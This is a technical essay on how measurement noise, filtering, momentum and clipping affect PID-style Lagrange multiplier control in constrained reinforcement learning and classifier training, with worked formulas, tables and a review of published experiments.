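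Now put the model back in the loop. Suppose that one extra unit of multiplier lowers the flag rate by one point, and that the model adjusts fully before the next measurement. Let $x_k$ be the distance between the multiplier and its correct value. If the multiplier is too high by $x_k$, the flag rate is too low by the same number of points, the measured violation is $-x_k+n_k$, and the update gives

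$$x_{k+1}=(1-K_I)\,x_k+K_I\,n_k .$$

This is an exponential moving average of the noise, with weight $K_I$ on each new value. Integral action is therefore literally a filter, as the engineers claim, provided the loop is closed. Each past error fades by 1% per update because the model's response corrects it. The standard deviation of $x$ settles at $\sigma\sqrt{K_I/(2-K_I)}$, which is 0.05. The random walk's standard deviation passes that level after about 50 updates and keeps growing.

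*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* makes the running total fade by design, replacing the sum with a weighted average that moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards each new violation.

That 2022 paper replaced the sum with an average because the sum grows rapidly when a policy starts out far over a tight limit, not because of noise. The average does bound the noise even without feedback, but it gives up the main advantage of integral control, because it can stay above zero only if the violation does. Holding a multiplier of 2 with proportional and integral gains that total 4 per point would require a permanent violation of half a point.

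### Why a proportional term both steadies the loop and passes on noise

The moving-average result assumed that the model adapts at once. A real model takes many updates to respond to a new penalty, and Platt and Barr's analysis showed that such a loop behaves like a mass on a spring. Without friction, random kicks make the mass swing further and further, so measurement noise builds up without limit even with the loop closed.

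A small model shows what a proportional term changes. Let $e_k$ be the true violation in percentage points, and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier that would hold it steady. Each unit of multiplier above $\lambda^*$ lowers the flag rate by $r$ points per update, and there is no friction:

$$e_{k+1}=e_k-r(\lambda_k-\lambda^*),\qquad \lambda_k=K_P(e_k+n_k)+K_I\sum_{j\le k}(e_j+n_j).$$

For small gains, the variance of the true violation settles at approximately

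$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{K_I}{K_P}+r\,K_P\right).$$

The ratio $K_I/K_P$ measures the noise that keeps circulating as oscillation, and a larger proportional gain damps it. The product $rK_P$ measures the fresh noise that the proportional term feeds into the model at each update, and a larger gain increases it. With $r=0.1$, $K_I=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.7$, the exact solution gives these typical errors (standard deviations), as long as the multiplier stays above zero:

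| $K_P$ | Error in the true flag rate (points) | Error in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 9.9 |

Raising $K_P$ from 0.01 to 0.1 makes even the multiplier steadier, because it removes an oscillation larger than the noise it adds. Going from 0.1 to 1 leaves the flag rate about as steady but makes the multiplier eight times as noisy. At 10, the controller corrects for the whole measured violation in one update, so each update moves the true rate by the full measurement error. Above about 20, each correction overshoots by more than the violation it corrects, and the loop becomes unstable. The best gain depends on how fast the model drifts, which this calculation leaves out.

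The table also reconciles two claims that seem to conflict. Sohrabi and colleagues report that damping increases steadily with the proportional gain. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated safety tasks, warns in its tuning notes that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate. A proportional term adds damping in continuous time, where each correction takes effect immediately. In training, the controller gets feedback only at the next update, and a strong enough correction overshoots before then.

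Sohrabi and colleagues tested their controller with and without noise. In one test, they trained an image classifier while limiting the share of active connections in each layer to 30%, a quantity that software can compute without sampling. The ordinary update pushed the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which reduced accuracy. With a proportional gain of 8 and no smoothing, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. As the gain increased further, the model eventually ended slightly over the limit.

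The other test required an income classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates to ten demographic groups. The unsmoothed proportional term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable, and larger gains made this worse. With heavy smoothing of that term, the controller reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for the ordinary update. The noise came from fluctuations in the model, which trained on random batches of 512 examples. A larger evaluation sample would not have removed this noise, because the software already measured the constraints on the whole training set before each multiplier update.

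### The experiments that introduced the method

Stooke and colleagues introduced the three-term multiplier in 2020 and tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. The robots range from a simple point that moves around the floor to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. A robot earns reward by reaching a goal, which then moves to a random place. Hazards are scattered around the arena, often directly in the way, and touching one adds to the cost but may not slow the robot down. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

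For each update, 104 copies of the task run for 128 steps each, giving 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes' worth. The software estimates the average cost from the episodes that end during the batch, and the controller computes the multiplier from this estimate and earlier ones. The policy then trains on the batch with PPO, a standard method that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

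Thirteen episodes are a small sample. In the earlier example of a robot that sometimes gets stuck, the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 60, and the limit was 30. The average over 13 such episodes would have a standard error of 17. The measurement is also slightly out of date. Each copy of the task needs nearly eight updates to finish an episode, so an episode's total includes costs from about eight successive versions of the policy.

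To cope with a multiplier that can jump, Stooke and colleagues did two things. They had the model predict future reward and future cost separately, because a single prediction of the penalised reward would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed. They also smoothed the cost measurements used in the proportional and derivative terms, so their experiments don't show that a proportional term can safely act on raw costs.

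**Proportional control.** The experiments on DoggoGoal2 used a cost limit of 50, varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude and set $K_P$ to 0, 0.25 or 1. With either nonzero $K_P$, most of the oscillation shrank to the level of the noise once $K_I$ exceeded 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high until $K_I$ approached 0.1. Proportional control also reached combinations of high final reward and low total violation during training that the integral-only controller did not reach at any gain tested. In three other tasks, it reduced total violation across the range of $K_I$ below 0.1. Each result is an average of four runs, which is few for such variable training, but the pattern held for robots of very different complexity.

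Raising $K_I$ without a proportional term also reduces the swings in cost. But on DoggoButton1, with a cost limit of 200, an integral-only controller with $K_I=0.1$ drove the multiplier back and forth between its extremes during the first 500 updates, and the robot ended with less reward than under proportional-integral control with $K_I=0.001$.

The apparent conflict with the formula $K_I\sigma$, which made the integral term the least noisy of the three, comes from the units. Costs in this task run into the hundreds, so a gain of 0.1 is large. The list of settings divides costs by ten, and if that applies to the controller's input, a batch 100 above the limit adds 1 to the multiplier in a single update. If the multiplier starts at zero, this gives the penalty half the weight in the policy's objective.

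Stooke and colleagues suggest that reward fell because the policy could no longer learn from reward at every update. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. If each update moved the policy only a little, alternating between reward and cost would have about the same effect as giving each half the weight. The loss of reward suggests that the steps were large enough for one batch's penalty to undo what the policy had learned from the previous batch. The experiment also does not show how much of the swinging came from noise and how much from real changes in cost.

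On the same task, adding a derivative term to either the integral-only or the proportional-integral controller removed the cost overshoot and made the cost rise more slowly as it approached the limit. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 in one task and from 50 to 100 in another. The derivative term again made the cost rise more gradually and overshoot less.

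In Platt and Barr's equations, a proportional term adds friction, whereas a derivative term of strength $\gamma$ multiplies the acceleration by $I+\gamma\,\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This adds mass in the direction that changes the cost $g$, which is why the approach slows down. A heavier object is slower to start moving, but with the same friction it also takes longer to stop swinging. This is a good reason to combine the derivative term with a proportional one.

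**Making gains transferable.** If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct multiplier also grows tenfold, so every gain has to grow tenfold too. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. In their tests with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, learning was nearly identical with this rescaling, whereas it differed dramatically without it. The gains still depend on the units of cost and on how noisy the cost measurement is.

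### What later comparisons found

Results since 2020 are mixed. The most favourable come from *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see through a simulated camera. It describes the PID method as consistently meeting the constraints and arguably the most effective method tested. The ordinary multiplier did not meet the constraints consistently because it fluctuated.

Yu and colleagues report the average rewards and costs of those archived runs, which cover six tasks at three levels of difficulty. The PID method earned more reward than the ordinary update in all 18 settings. Its average cost was within the limit in nine settings and at most 5% over in the others, so "consistently" is a slight overstatement. The ordinary update was within the limit in only three settings, and in one its cost was nearly double the limit.

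Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found no such clear winner. They compared the ordinary update, a proportional-integral controller and a fixed multiplier on eight tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting. The best method varied between tasks, and even between the two cost limits on the same task. Results varied so much between runs that a method that stayed within the limit on average could still exceed it in individual runs.

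This is the more statistically careful comparison, but it provides little evidence about proportional damping. Spoor and colleagues tested only one controller setting, with $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ and no derivative term, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Because the two gains were equal, the proportional term was no larger than what the integral term added in one update. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains up to thousands of times the integral gain. Under the paper's stated update rules, the ordinary method also had a gain of 0.035, 350 times the controller's integral gain. The study therefore mostly compares a fast integral controller with a very slow one.

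Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, cite that study for the claim that PID control frequently fails to beat the ordinary update, so this is not independent evidence. Their own experiments do provide independent evidence. On eight tasks with five runs each, PID control partly reduced the oscillations but often lowered final reward. They used SAC, a training method that reuses stored experience and so has a less current estimate of cost, which may explain some of the difference from results with PPO.

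Their alternative adds a quadratic penalty, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}F^2$, where $F$ is the violation. The gradient of this penalty, $\rho F\,\nabla F$, equals the extra gradient the policy would receive if the multiplier were larger by $\rho F$. The quadratic penalty is therefore a proportional term while the constraint is active. Its success is hard to interpret as evidence against proportional action, though it may be evidence against the particular gains in the PID baseline.

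The most common complaint about PID control concerns its gains. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* accepts that PID control reduces oscillation but calls it highly sensitive to the gains, which rarely transfer between tasks. The paper proposes a competing method, as most critics of PID control do, but the noise formulas make its complaint believable, because a gain that suits one level of $\sigma$ will be too high for a task where costs vary ten times as much.

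However, a steadier multiplier does not always make training safer. Yu and colleagues' own method recomputes the multiplier from scratch for each batch and can apply a penalty before the average cost reaches the limit. On one simulated robot, Ant, its multiplier moved by an average of 0.087 per update, compared with 0.0075 for the ordinary update. Yet cost exceeded the limit in only 6.7% of updates, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary update, and final reward was almost the same. Part of the improvement came from keeping a larger margin below the limit of 25, since average cost ended at 19.7 rather than 22.5.

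## Filtering the measurement, and the delay it adds

A developer who cannot afford more responses per update can average over several updates instead. The usual tool is the exponential moving average, which mixes each new measurement $y_k$ into a running average $m_k$ with weight $\gamma$:

$$m_k=(1-\gamma)\,m_{k-1}+\gamma\,y_k .$$

With $\gamma=1$ there is no filtering. Machine learning papers usually quote the weight on the past, so "smoothing of 0.95" means $\gamma=0.05$.

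### Less noise, older information

In the current average, a measurement from $j$ updates ago has weight $\gamma(1-\gamma)^j$. The variance of a weighted sum of independent errors is the sum of the squared weights times $\sigma^2$, so the noise variance in the average is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^2(1-\gamma)^{2j}=\frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The same weights determine how far the average trails a steady trend. A measurement that is $j$ updates old misses $j$ updates' worth of change, so the lag is the average age of the data:

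$$\sum_{j\ge 0} j\,\gamma(1-\gamma)^j=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \text{updates}.$$

A plain average of the last $(2-\gamma)/\gamma$ measurements, which is 39 for $\gamma=0.05$, has exactly the same noise and lag as the smoothed measurement. In the running example, smoothing of 0.95 therefore gives the precision of 15,600 responses with only 400 new responses per measurement, but most of the 15,600 come from earlier versions of the model.

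Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional term with a factor of 0.95 and the derivative term with a factor of 0.9, and left the integral term unfiltered. A factor of 0.95 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 16% of its original value and adds a lag of 19 updates, while a factor of 0.9 reduces it to 23% and adds a lag of 9. For the robot that sometimes gets stuck, which has a cost limit of 30, the 0.95 filter would reduce the standard error of a 13-episode batch from 17 to 2.7.

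In exchange, the proportional term responds to costs that are about 250,000 simulation steps (19 updates) old. The runs on DoggoButton1 lasted 40 million steps, or about 3,000 updates. The lag matters little if the cost takes hundreds of updates to change.

The filter can also be a median. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) takes the median of the last eight estimates because the raw signal for its multiplier "tends to become explosive". If the noise is normally distributed, a median of eight leaves 41% of it, while a plain average of eight leaves 35%. Both lag by 3.5 updates, but a single extreme batch hardly changes the median.

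For rare harms, this is a disadvantage. If the true flag rate is 0.1%, two thirds of 400-response batches contain no flags, so the median of eight batches is zero about three quarters of the time. On average, the median understates the flag rate by more than half.

### A slope measured over 15 updates

The derivative term needs more help than the others, because a one-step difference is mostly noise. Stooke and colleagues combined two remedies: they smoothed the measurement and then compared the smoothed value with the one from 15 updates earlier. Suppose the flag rate has been rising by 0.1 points per update for some time, and each measurement has noise of 0.7 points:

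| Difference taken | Real change (points) | Noise (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update, raw | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| One update, smoothed (0.9) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 15 updates, raw | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 15 updates, smoothed (0.9) | 1.5 | 0.20 | 7.4 |

Smoothing the measurement or taking its difference over 15 updates makes the trend barely visible, and doing both makes it clear. But the resulting estimate is 16.5 updates old, because a difference over 15 updates measures the slope at the middle of that window, 7.5 updates ago, and the smoothing adds another 9 updates of delay.

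The filtering delay matters for the derivative term, which is supposed to anticipate violations. On a steady rise, the smoothed proportional term is based on a violation that is too low by 19 updates' worth of change, while the derivative term adds 15 updates' worth. If the two gains are equal, their sum equals an unfiltered proportional response from four updates ago, so most of the derivative term's apparent anticipation only offsets the proportional filter's lag. The combination is still useful because its noise is 0.27 points at gains of 1, compared with 1.57 for the unfiltered terms.

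The derivative term corrects for the delay only when cost is rising. When cost falls steadily, the proportional term still responds to the violation from 19 updates earlier, so the penalty stays high for too long.

### The best weight for a drifting rate

Suppose the true flag rate drifts by a steady $c$ points per update. The filtered value is wrong by $c(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ because of lag, and by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2\gamma/(2-\gamma)$ because of noise. The mean squared error is

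$$E(\gamma)=c^2\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^2+\frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With $c=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.7$, the errors in points are:

| Weight on new data ($\gamma$) | Lag error | Noise | Total (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.96 |

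At this rate of drift, smoothing of 0.95 is worse than no filter at all.

For small weights, $E$ is approximately $c^2/\gamma^2+\sigma^2\gamma/2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\gamma^3\approx\frac{4c^2}{\sigma^2},$$

so the best weight is about the cube root of 0.0204, or 0.27. Minimising the full expression gives 0.23, but the difference hardly matters because the error is nearly flat there (0.303 points against 0.308).

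The cube root makes the answer fairly forgiving. Drift has to become eight times faster before the best weight quadruples:

| Drift (points per update) | Best weight, formula | Best weight, exact | Error at the exact best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | not usable | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The formula assumes a small weight, so it fails when drift is very fast. A weight of 0.05 is right only when the flag rate moves by about one point every 240 updates. No fixed weight suits a run where the rate moves quickly at first and then settles.

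Quadrupling the number of responses in a batch halves $\sigma$, so the best filter is lighter. Under the approximation, the total error falls by only about 37%, because part of the benefit of lower noise goes into reducing lag.

This assumes that the drift keeps going in one direction. If the rate instead takes an independent random step at each update, with a typical size of 0.05 points, many of the steps cancel and old data stay useful for longer. The best weight is then about 0.07 instead of 0.23. The developer therefore needs to know something about the drift's pattern as well as its speed, which is hard to learn from measurements this noisy.

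### How lag brings oscillation back

So far the filter has only had to display the flag rate accurately. In a control loop, the multiplier is adjusted using the filtered value, and the model then responds to the multiplier.

If the proportional term acts on an outdated measurement of the violation, it keeps correcting after the correction has stopped being useful. A lag of 19 updates is negligible in an oscillation that lasts 2,000 updates, but it is about a fifth of a cycle in one that lasts 100.

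The frictionless model from the discussion of proportional gain, with the same settings, shows the size of the effect. Adding smoothing of 0.95 to the proportional term only changes the typical errors as follows:

| $K_P$ | Flag-rate error, raw | Flag-rate error, smoothed | Multiplier error, raw | Multiplier error, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
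| 10 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 9.9 | 1.2 |

At a gain of 1, the filter makes the multiplier almost five times steadier but the true flag rate slightly less steady. The model responds slowly to the multiplier, so it was already mostly averaging out rapid jumps in the penalty. The filter's remaining effect is lag, which causes swings of about 86 updates in a loop that previously returned to the limit without oscillating. Each swing is about a sixth the size of the last.

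At a gain of 0.1, the filter provides almost no benefit and loses some accuracy. Filtering is most useful when the gain is high, or when jumps in the multiplier do harm that this simple model leaves out, such as the lost reward in Stooke and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the integral term should stay unfiltered

It might seem tidier to filter the measurement once and give every term the filtered value. Write $\ell=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ for the lag, and let $m_k$ now be the filtered violation, starting from zero. The definition of the average implies $e_k-m_k=\ell\,(m_k-m_{k-1})$, and adding this up over all updates gives

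$$\sum_{j\le k} m_j=\sum_{j\le k} e_j-\ell\,m_k .$$

A proportional-integral controller that filters everything therefore computes

$$K_P\,m_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}m_j=(K_P-K_I\,\ell)\,m_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j .$$

This is the same as leaving the integral term unfiltered and reducing the proportional gain by $K_I\ell$. With $K_I=0.01$ and a lag of 19 updates, the reduction is 0.19. That lowers a proportional gain of 1 to 0.81, which does little harm, but it lowers a gain of 0.1 to −0.09, and a negative proportional term removes damping.

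In the frictionless model with $K_P=0.1$ and no filter, each swing is about 36% of the size of the one before. Filtering only the proportional term raises this to 49%. Filtering both terms makes each swing nearly twice the size of the last, so the loop never settles.

### Momentum on the multiplier

A similar problem arises when a developer updates the multiplier with a standard optimiser. Many optimisers use momentum, meaning that each step includes a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. With step size $\alpha$, a single violation $e$ adds $\alpha e$ to the multiplier at once, then $\alpha\beta e$, then $\alpha\beta^2e$, and so on, for a total of $\alpha e/(1-\beta)$. An integral controller with gain $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ would have added the whole amount immediately. Momentum is behind by an amount that fades over time, and this shortfall is a smoothed proportional term with a negative gain:

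$$K_I=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta},\qquad K_P=-\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

Sohrabi and colleagues proved this equivalence. For $\alpha=0.01$ and the common choice $\beta=0.9$, the integral gain is 0.1 and the proportional gain is −0.9. Momentum is equivalent to the filtered integral term. In ordinary training, momentum helps by continuing in a direction that has worked, but here it keeps raising the penalty after the violation has ended.

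One test of this used a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate two species of iris. The problem had one constraint for each of 70 flowers, and every violation could be computed exactly. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, neither of the two standard forms of momentum converged to the correct multipliers at any step size tried.

Their larger experiment, which limited the share of active connections in an image classifier, gives weaker evidence. With a limit of 50%, the share ended 17.0 points below the limit under the ordinary update and 16.0 points below it with momentum of 0.3, so momentum did no extra harm. With a limit of 10%, the overshoot was 2.1 points with momentum and 0.9 without. Momentum of 0.3 is mild, and the formula gives it a negative proportional gain less than half as large as its integral gain.

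*Negative* momentum gives a positive proportional term in the simpler form of momentum. But with the 50% limit it also overshot by 17.0 points, while a separate proportional term with a gain of 9.6 missed the limit by only 0.2 points. A developer who wants damping should therefore add a separate proportional term. The optimiser's defaults are also worth checking, because a multiplier update that uses Adam normally includes positive momentum. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* uses Adam for this update after taking its median.

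### What control engineers filter

Control engineers have long debated how to filter measurements. Many industrial controllers filter only the derivative term, with a filter time set to a fixed fraction of the derivative time ($K_D/K_P$). In *Simultaneous design of proportional–integral–derivative controller and measurement filter by optimisation*, Soltesz, Grimholt and Skogestad (2016) cite earlier work that recommends filtering the whole measurement instead.

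When the flag rate is noisy, filtering only the derivative leaves too much noise. With both gains at 1, applying the 15-update difference and smoothing of 0.9 to the derivative term leaves 0.79 points of noise, mostly from the raw proportional term. Smoothing the proportional term as well reduces the noise to 0.27 points.

Filtering the whole measurement is safe in a factory because the filters are very short. Segovia, Hägglund and Åström, in *Design of Measurement Noise Filters for PID Control*, set the filter time to

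$$T_f=\frac{\alpha}{\omega_{gc}},\qquad \alpha\ \text{between}\ 0.01\ \text{and}\ 0.05 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a design constant, unrelated to the step size above, and $\omega_{gc}$ is the gain crossover frequency, roughly the fastest fluctuation the loop can correct. They also warn that proportional action tends to disappear when the filter time approaches the integral time, $K_P/K_I$. The identity above gives the same limit, since $K_P-K_I\ell$ is zero when the lag equals $K_P/K_I$.

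In their worked example, the process has a delay of 0.075 time units and the recommended filter adds about 0.006. They treat the filter as part of the process and recalculate the gains, which are then slightly lower. Depending on the tuning method, the total error after a disturbance rises by 7% to 19%, which they consider a small drawback.

The rule does not carry over well to training because a training run has only one reading per update. A factory sensor can take many readings in the time the process needs to respond, so even a short filter can average a lot of them. In the frictionless model with a proportional gain of 1, the crossover frequency is about 0.1 radians per update, so $\alpha=0.05$ allows a lag of half an update. A filter with that lag puts a weight of two thirds on new data and leaves 71% of the noise. Smoothing of 0.95 in the same model gives $\alpha=1.9$, almost 40 times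 the recommended maximum.

A filter nearly as slow as the controller, like the one here, affects stability and performance as well as noise. Soltesz and colleagues recommend choosing the gains and the filter together in such cases. Their method minimises the total error after a disturbance, subject to limits on noise in the control signal and on sensitivity to errors in the process model. A developer cannot apply it directly without a model of how the flag rate responds to the penalty, but the recommendation still applies, because a gain tuned without the filter is probably wrong once the filter is added.

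Choosing the filter and controller together can also improve control. In *Control Signal Constraints and Filter Order Selection for PI and PID Controllers*, Larsson and Hägglund searched for the best controllers that kept noise in the control signal below a fixed level. For one simple process, adding a filter to a proportional-integral controller let them double the proportional gain, and the total error after a disturbance fell from 1.15 to 0.77.

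With the simplest kind of filter, comparable to a single moving average, the best derivative gain was zero. Taking a derivative amplifies fast noise in proportion to its frequency, and this filter only just cancels that amplification. With a second-order filter, which cuts off fast noise more sharply, the derivative term helped, and the error fell to 0.55. The best linear controller of any kind had an error of 0.47.

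The textbook chapter *Derivative Filter Design* reports that 80% of PID controllers in use have the derivative part switched off. It gives difficult tuning as one reason, and notes that the derivative part helps less as delay becomes longer relative to the response time of the process. Heavy smoothing adds to this delay, so it reduces the benefit.

### The νPI controller and its fairness test

The controller that Sohrabi and colleagues designed, called νPI, has no derivative term and filters only the proportional one:

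$$\xi_k=\nu\,\xi_{k-1}+(1-\nu)\,e_k,\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_0+K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j .$$

The smoothing $\nu$ is the weight on the past, so $\gamma=1-\nu$. For constraints that the software can measure without noise, they recommend $\nu=0$.

In the income-prediction test, the multipliers were unstable without smoothing. The 92.4% training accuracy (against 89% for the ordinary update) came with $\nu=0.99$, the heaviest smoothing tested. This smoothing leaves 7% of the noise and lags by 99 updates. The multipliers changed only once per epoch (one pass through the training data), so the proportional term was responding to violations from about 99 epochs earlier.

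A term this slow probably no longer works as a proportional one. The best gains were $K_P=5$ and $K_I=0.03$. With $\nu=0.99$, a new violation moves the proportional term by only $5\times0.01=0.05$ times the violation's size, which is similar to the integral term's 0.03. This contribution then fades over roughly a hundred epochs. For violations much shorter than that, νPI behaves like an integral controller with a gain of 0.08. Part of its advantage may therefore come from a faster integral response that forgets old violations. However, Sohrabi and colleagues had already chosen 0.03 as the best step size for the ordinary update, so simply raising it would probably not have worked as well.

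The fluctuation that the filter removed, which Sohrabi and colleagues call noise, came from real changes in the model and not from sampling error, because the software measured the violations on the whole training set. Some of the ten groups, defined by sex and race, are probably small, so a few people crossing the decision threshold could noticeably change a group's rate.

The controller need not react to a movement that reverses before the multiplier can affect the model, whether or not the movement is real, and a filter is a sensible way to ignore it. Whether the movement is real does affect the choice of remedy, which here would probably have been larger training batches or a smaller step size for the model.

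It also matters for the finished model, which is a single snapshot and keeps whatever violation it has when the snapshot is taken. With or without smoothing, every constrained run ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%, compared with 20% for the unconstrained model. Smoothing did improve accuracy and reduce the violation sooner.

A developer who measures flag rates can separate the two sources of scatter because the size of the sampling error is known. If measurements from 400 responses scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and sampling accounts for 0.7 points, the model itself is moving by about $\sqrt{1.0^2-0.7^2} \approx 0.7$ points from update to update, because variances add. Even an unlimited number of responses would then remove only about 30% of the scatter.

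On problems without noise, smoothing only made the controller worse. On the iris task, the controller converged for the widest range of gains without smoothing, and for no gains with $\nu=0.9$. On a two-variable problem, smoothing of 0.95 caused oscillations. Sohrabi and colleagues compare the effect of smoothing on this problem to positive momentum, since the multiplier rises faster after a long violation.

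*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) later supplied a theory for the version without smoothing. For equality constraints, it proves that a proportional-integral multiplier produces exactly the same sequence of model parameters as the older augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty on the violation. For inequality constraints, both methods converge to the same solutions. With a large enough proportional gain, the controller can reach every well-behaved local solution, including some that the ordinary update cannot reach. Larger gains reduce oscillation further but can make the problem ill-conditioned (much steeper in some directions than in others), which slows training.

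This gives a developer a reason to limit the proportional gain even when measurements are perfect. But the proof applies only if the model takes one gradient step per multiplier update, and Stooke and colleagues' policy took several. When the model takes several steps per update, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend adding the quadratic penalty explicitly. Their equivalence result also doesn't cover the smoothing that made νPI work on the fairness task.

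## How clipping turns noise into a lasting penalty

Averaging removes noise because errors above the true value cancel errors below it. A negative multiplier would reward the model for flagged responses, so the software clips the multiplier, replacing any negative result with zero. Clipping removes some of the downward errors but none of the upward ones, so the two no longer cancel out.

Suppose the true violation is zero and the noise $n$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise averages zero, but its positive part does not:

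$$\mathrm{E}[\max(0,n)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.40\,\sigma .$$

With 400 responses per update and a true flag rate of 2%, the measured rate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.7 percentage points, and clipping negative errors to zero leaves an average error of 0.28 points. A clipped proportional term with a gain of 1 per point would therefore apply an average penalty of 0.28 to a model exactly at the limit. The three-term controller of Stooke and colleagues clips the accumulated violation, the latest rise in cost, and the final multiplier.

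### The one-sided derivative

The derivative term responds only to rises in the measurement. When the true flag rate is flat, the difference between two successive measurements is pure noise with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and its positive part averages

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\approx 0.56\,\sigma .$$

At a gain of 1, that is an average penalty of 0.39 even though the flag rate has not risen. Real changes in the flag rate alter the penalty only slightly. It averages 0.45 if the rate climbs by 0.1 points per update, and still averages 0.35 if the rate falls by the same amount.

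Filtering reduces the penalty caused by noise. With smoothing of 0.9 and a difference taken over 15 updates, the penalty averages 0.08 when the true flag rate is flat and 1.5 when it climbs by 0.1 points per update.

The effect of a constant excess depends on the multiplier required to hold the flag rate at the limit. If the required multiplier is 2 and the derivative term adds 0.4 on average, the integral term settles near 1.6 and the total is correct. But the integral term cannot go below zero. If the required multiplier is only 0.1, the integral term falls to zero and the derivative term still adds more than is required. The excess then pushes the flag rate below the limit until a negative proportional term offsets it.

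### A running total with a floor at zero

Even without a derivative term, the integral term biases the multiplier upward. Suppose a model's true flag rate is slightly below the limit, by $m$ points. The model needs no penalty, and without noise the multiplier would fall to zero and stay there. With noise, a batch whose flag rate is above the limit by chance raises the multiplier, which then takes many updates to drift back down. Batches with unusually low flag rates don't fully offset this, because they have no effect when the multiplier is already clipped at zero.

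The average follows from a balance. Each update's noise adds $K_I^2\sigma^2$ to the mean square of the multiplier, and the downward drift removes about $2K_I m\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average multiplier. Once the two are equal,

$$\bar\lambda\approx\frac{K_I\,\sigma^2}{2m}.$$

This leaves out the effect of the clipping itself on the mean square, so it comes out somewhat high, and badly so when $m$ is larger than the noise. The original running example had a gain of 10, which is 0.1 per percentage point. With that gain and $\sigma=0.7$:

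| True rate below the limit (points) | Average multiplier, formula | Average multiplier, exact for normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

So a model with a flag rate of 1.9% carries an average penalty of about 0.2 for being close to a 2% limit.

The table holds the flag rate fixed. In a real loop, the penalty lowers the flag rate further, which increases $m$ and shrinks the penalty. If each unit of multiplier immediately lowers the flag rate by one point, the penalty falls from 0.21 to below 0.1. This is small for a language model with 400 responses per update, but the penalty can be large in robotics. For the robot that sometimes gets stuck, a 13-episode batch has a standard error of 17, so with $K_I=0.01$ and a true cost one unit below the limit, the formula gives a penalty of 1.4. The penalty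 would then outweigh the reward in the training objective, even though the robot already complies.

Larger batches reduce the integral's bias faster than the derivative's. Quadrupling the number of responses halves $\sigma$, which halves the derivative's bias and cuts the integral's to about a quarter.

All of these errors push the penalty too high. A developer who cares only about staying under the limit might welcome the extra penalty as a safety margin, but nobody chose that margin, and its size changes with the batch size.

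### What to add to the multiplier

The bias depends on which signal drives the multiplier. The usual choice is the signed violation, which lets a batch below the limit offset a batch above it. According to Liu and colleagues, its drawback is that it keeps passing on noise from constraints that are comfortably satisfied.

Another option is to update the multiplier using the positive part of the violation, so that it responds only to batches over the limit. Noise can then raise the multiplier, but no later measurement can lower it. With a gain of 0.1 and a true flag rate at the limit, the multiplier rises by an average of 0.028 per update, or 2.8 over 100 updates. Even if the true rate is half a point below the limit, the multiplier rises by about 1 over 100 updates.

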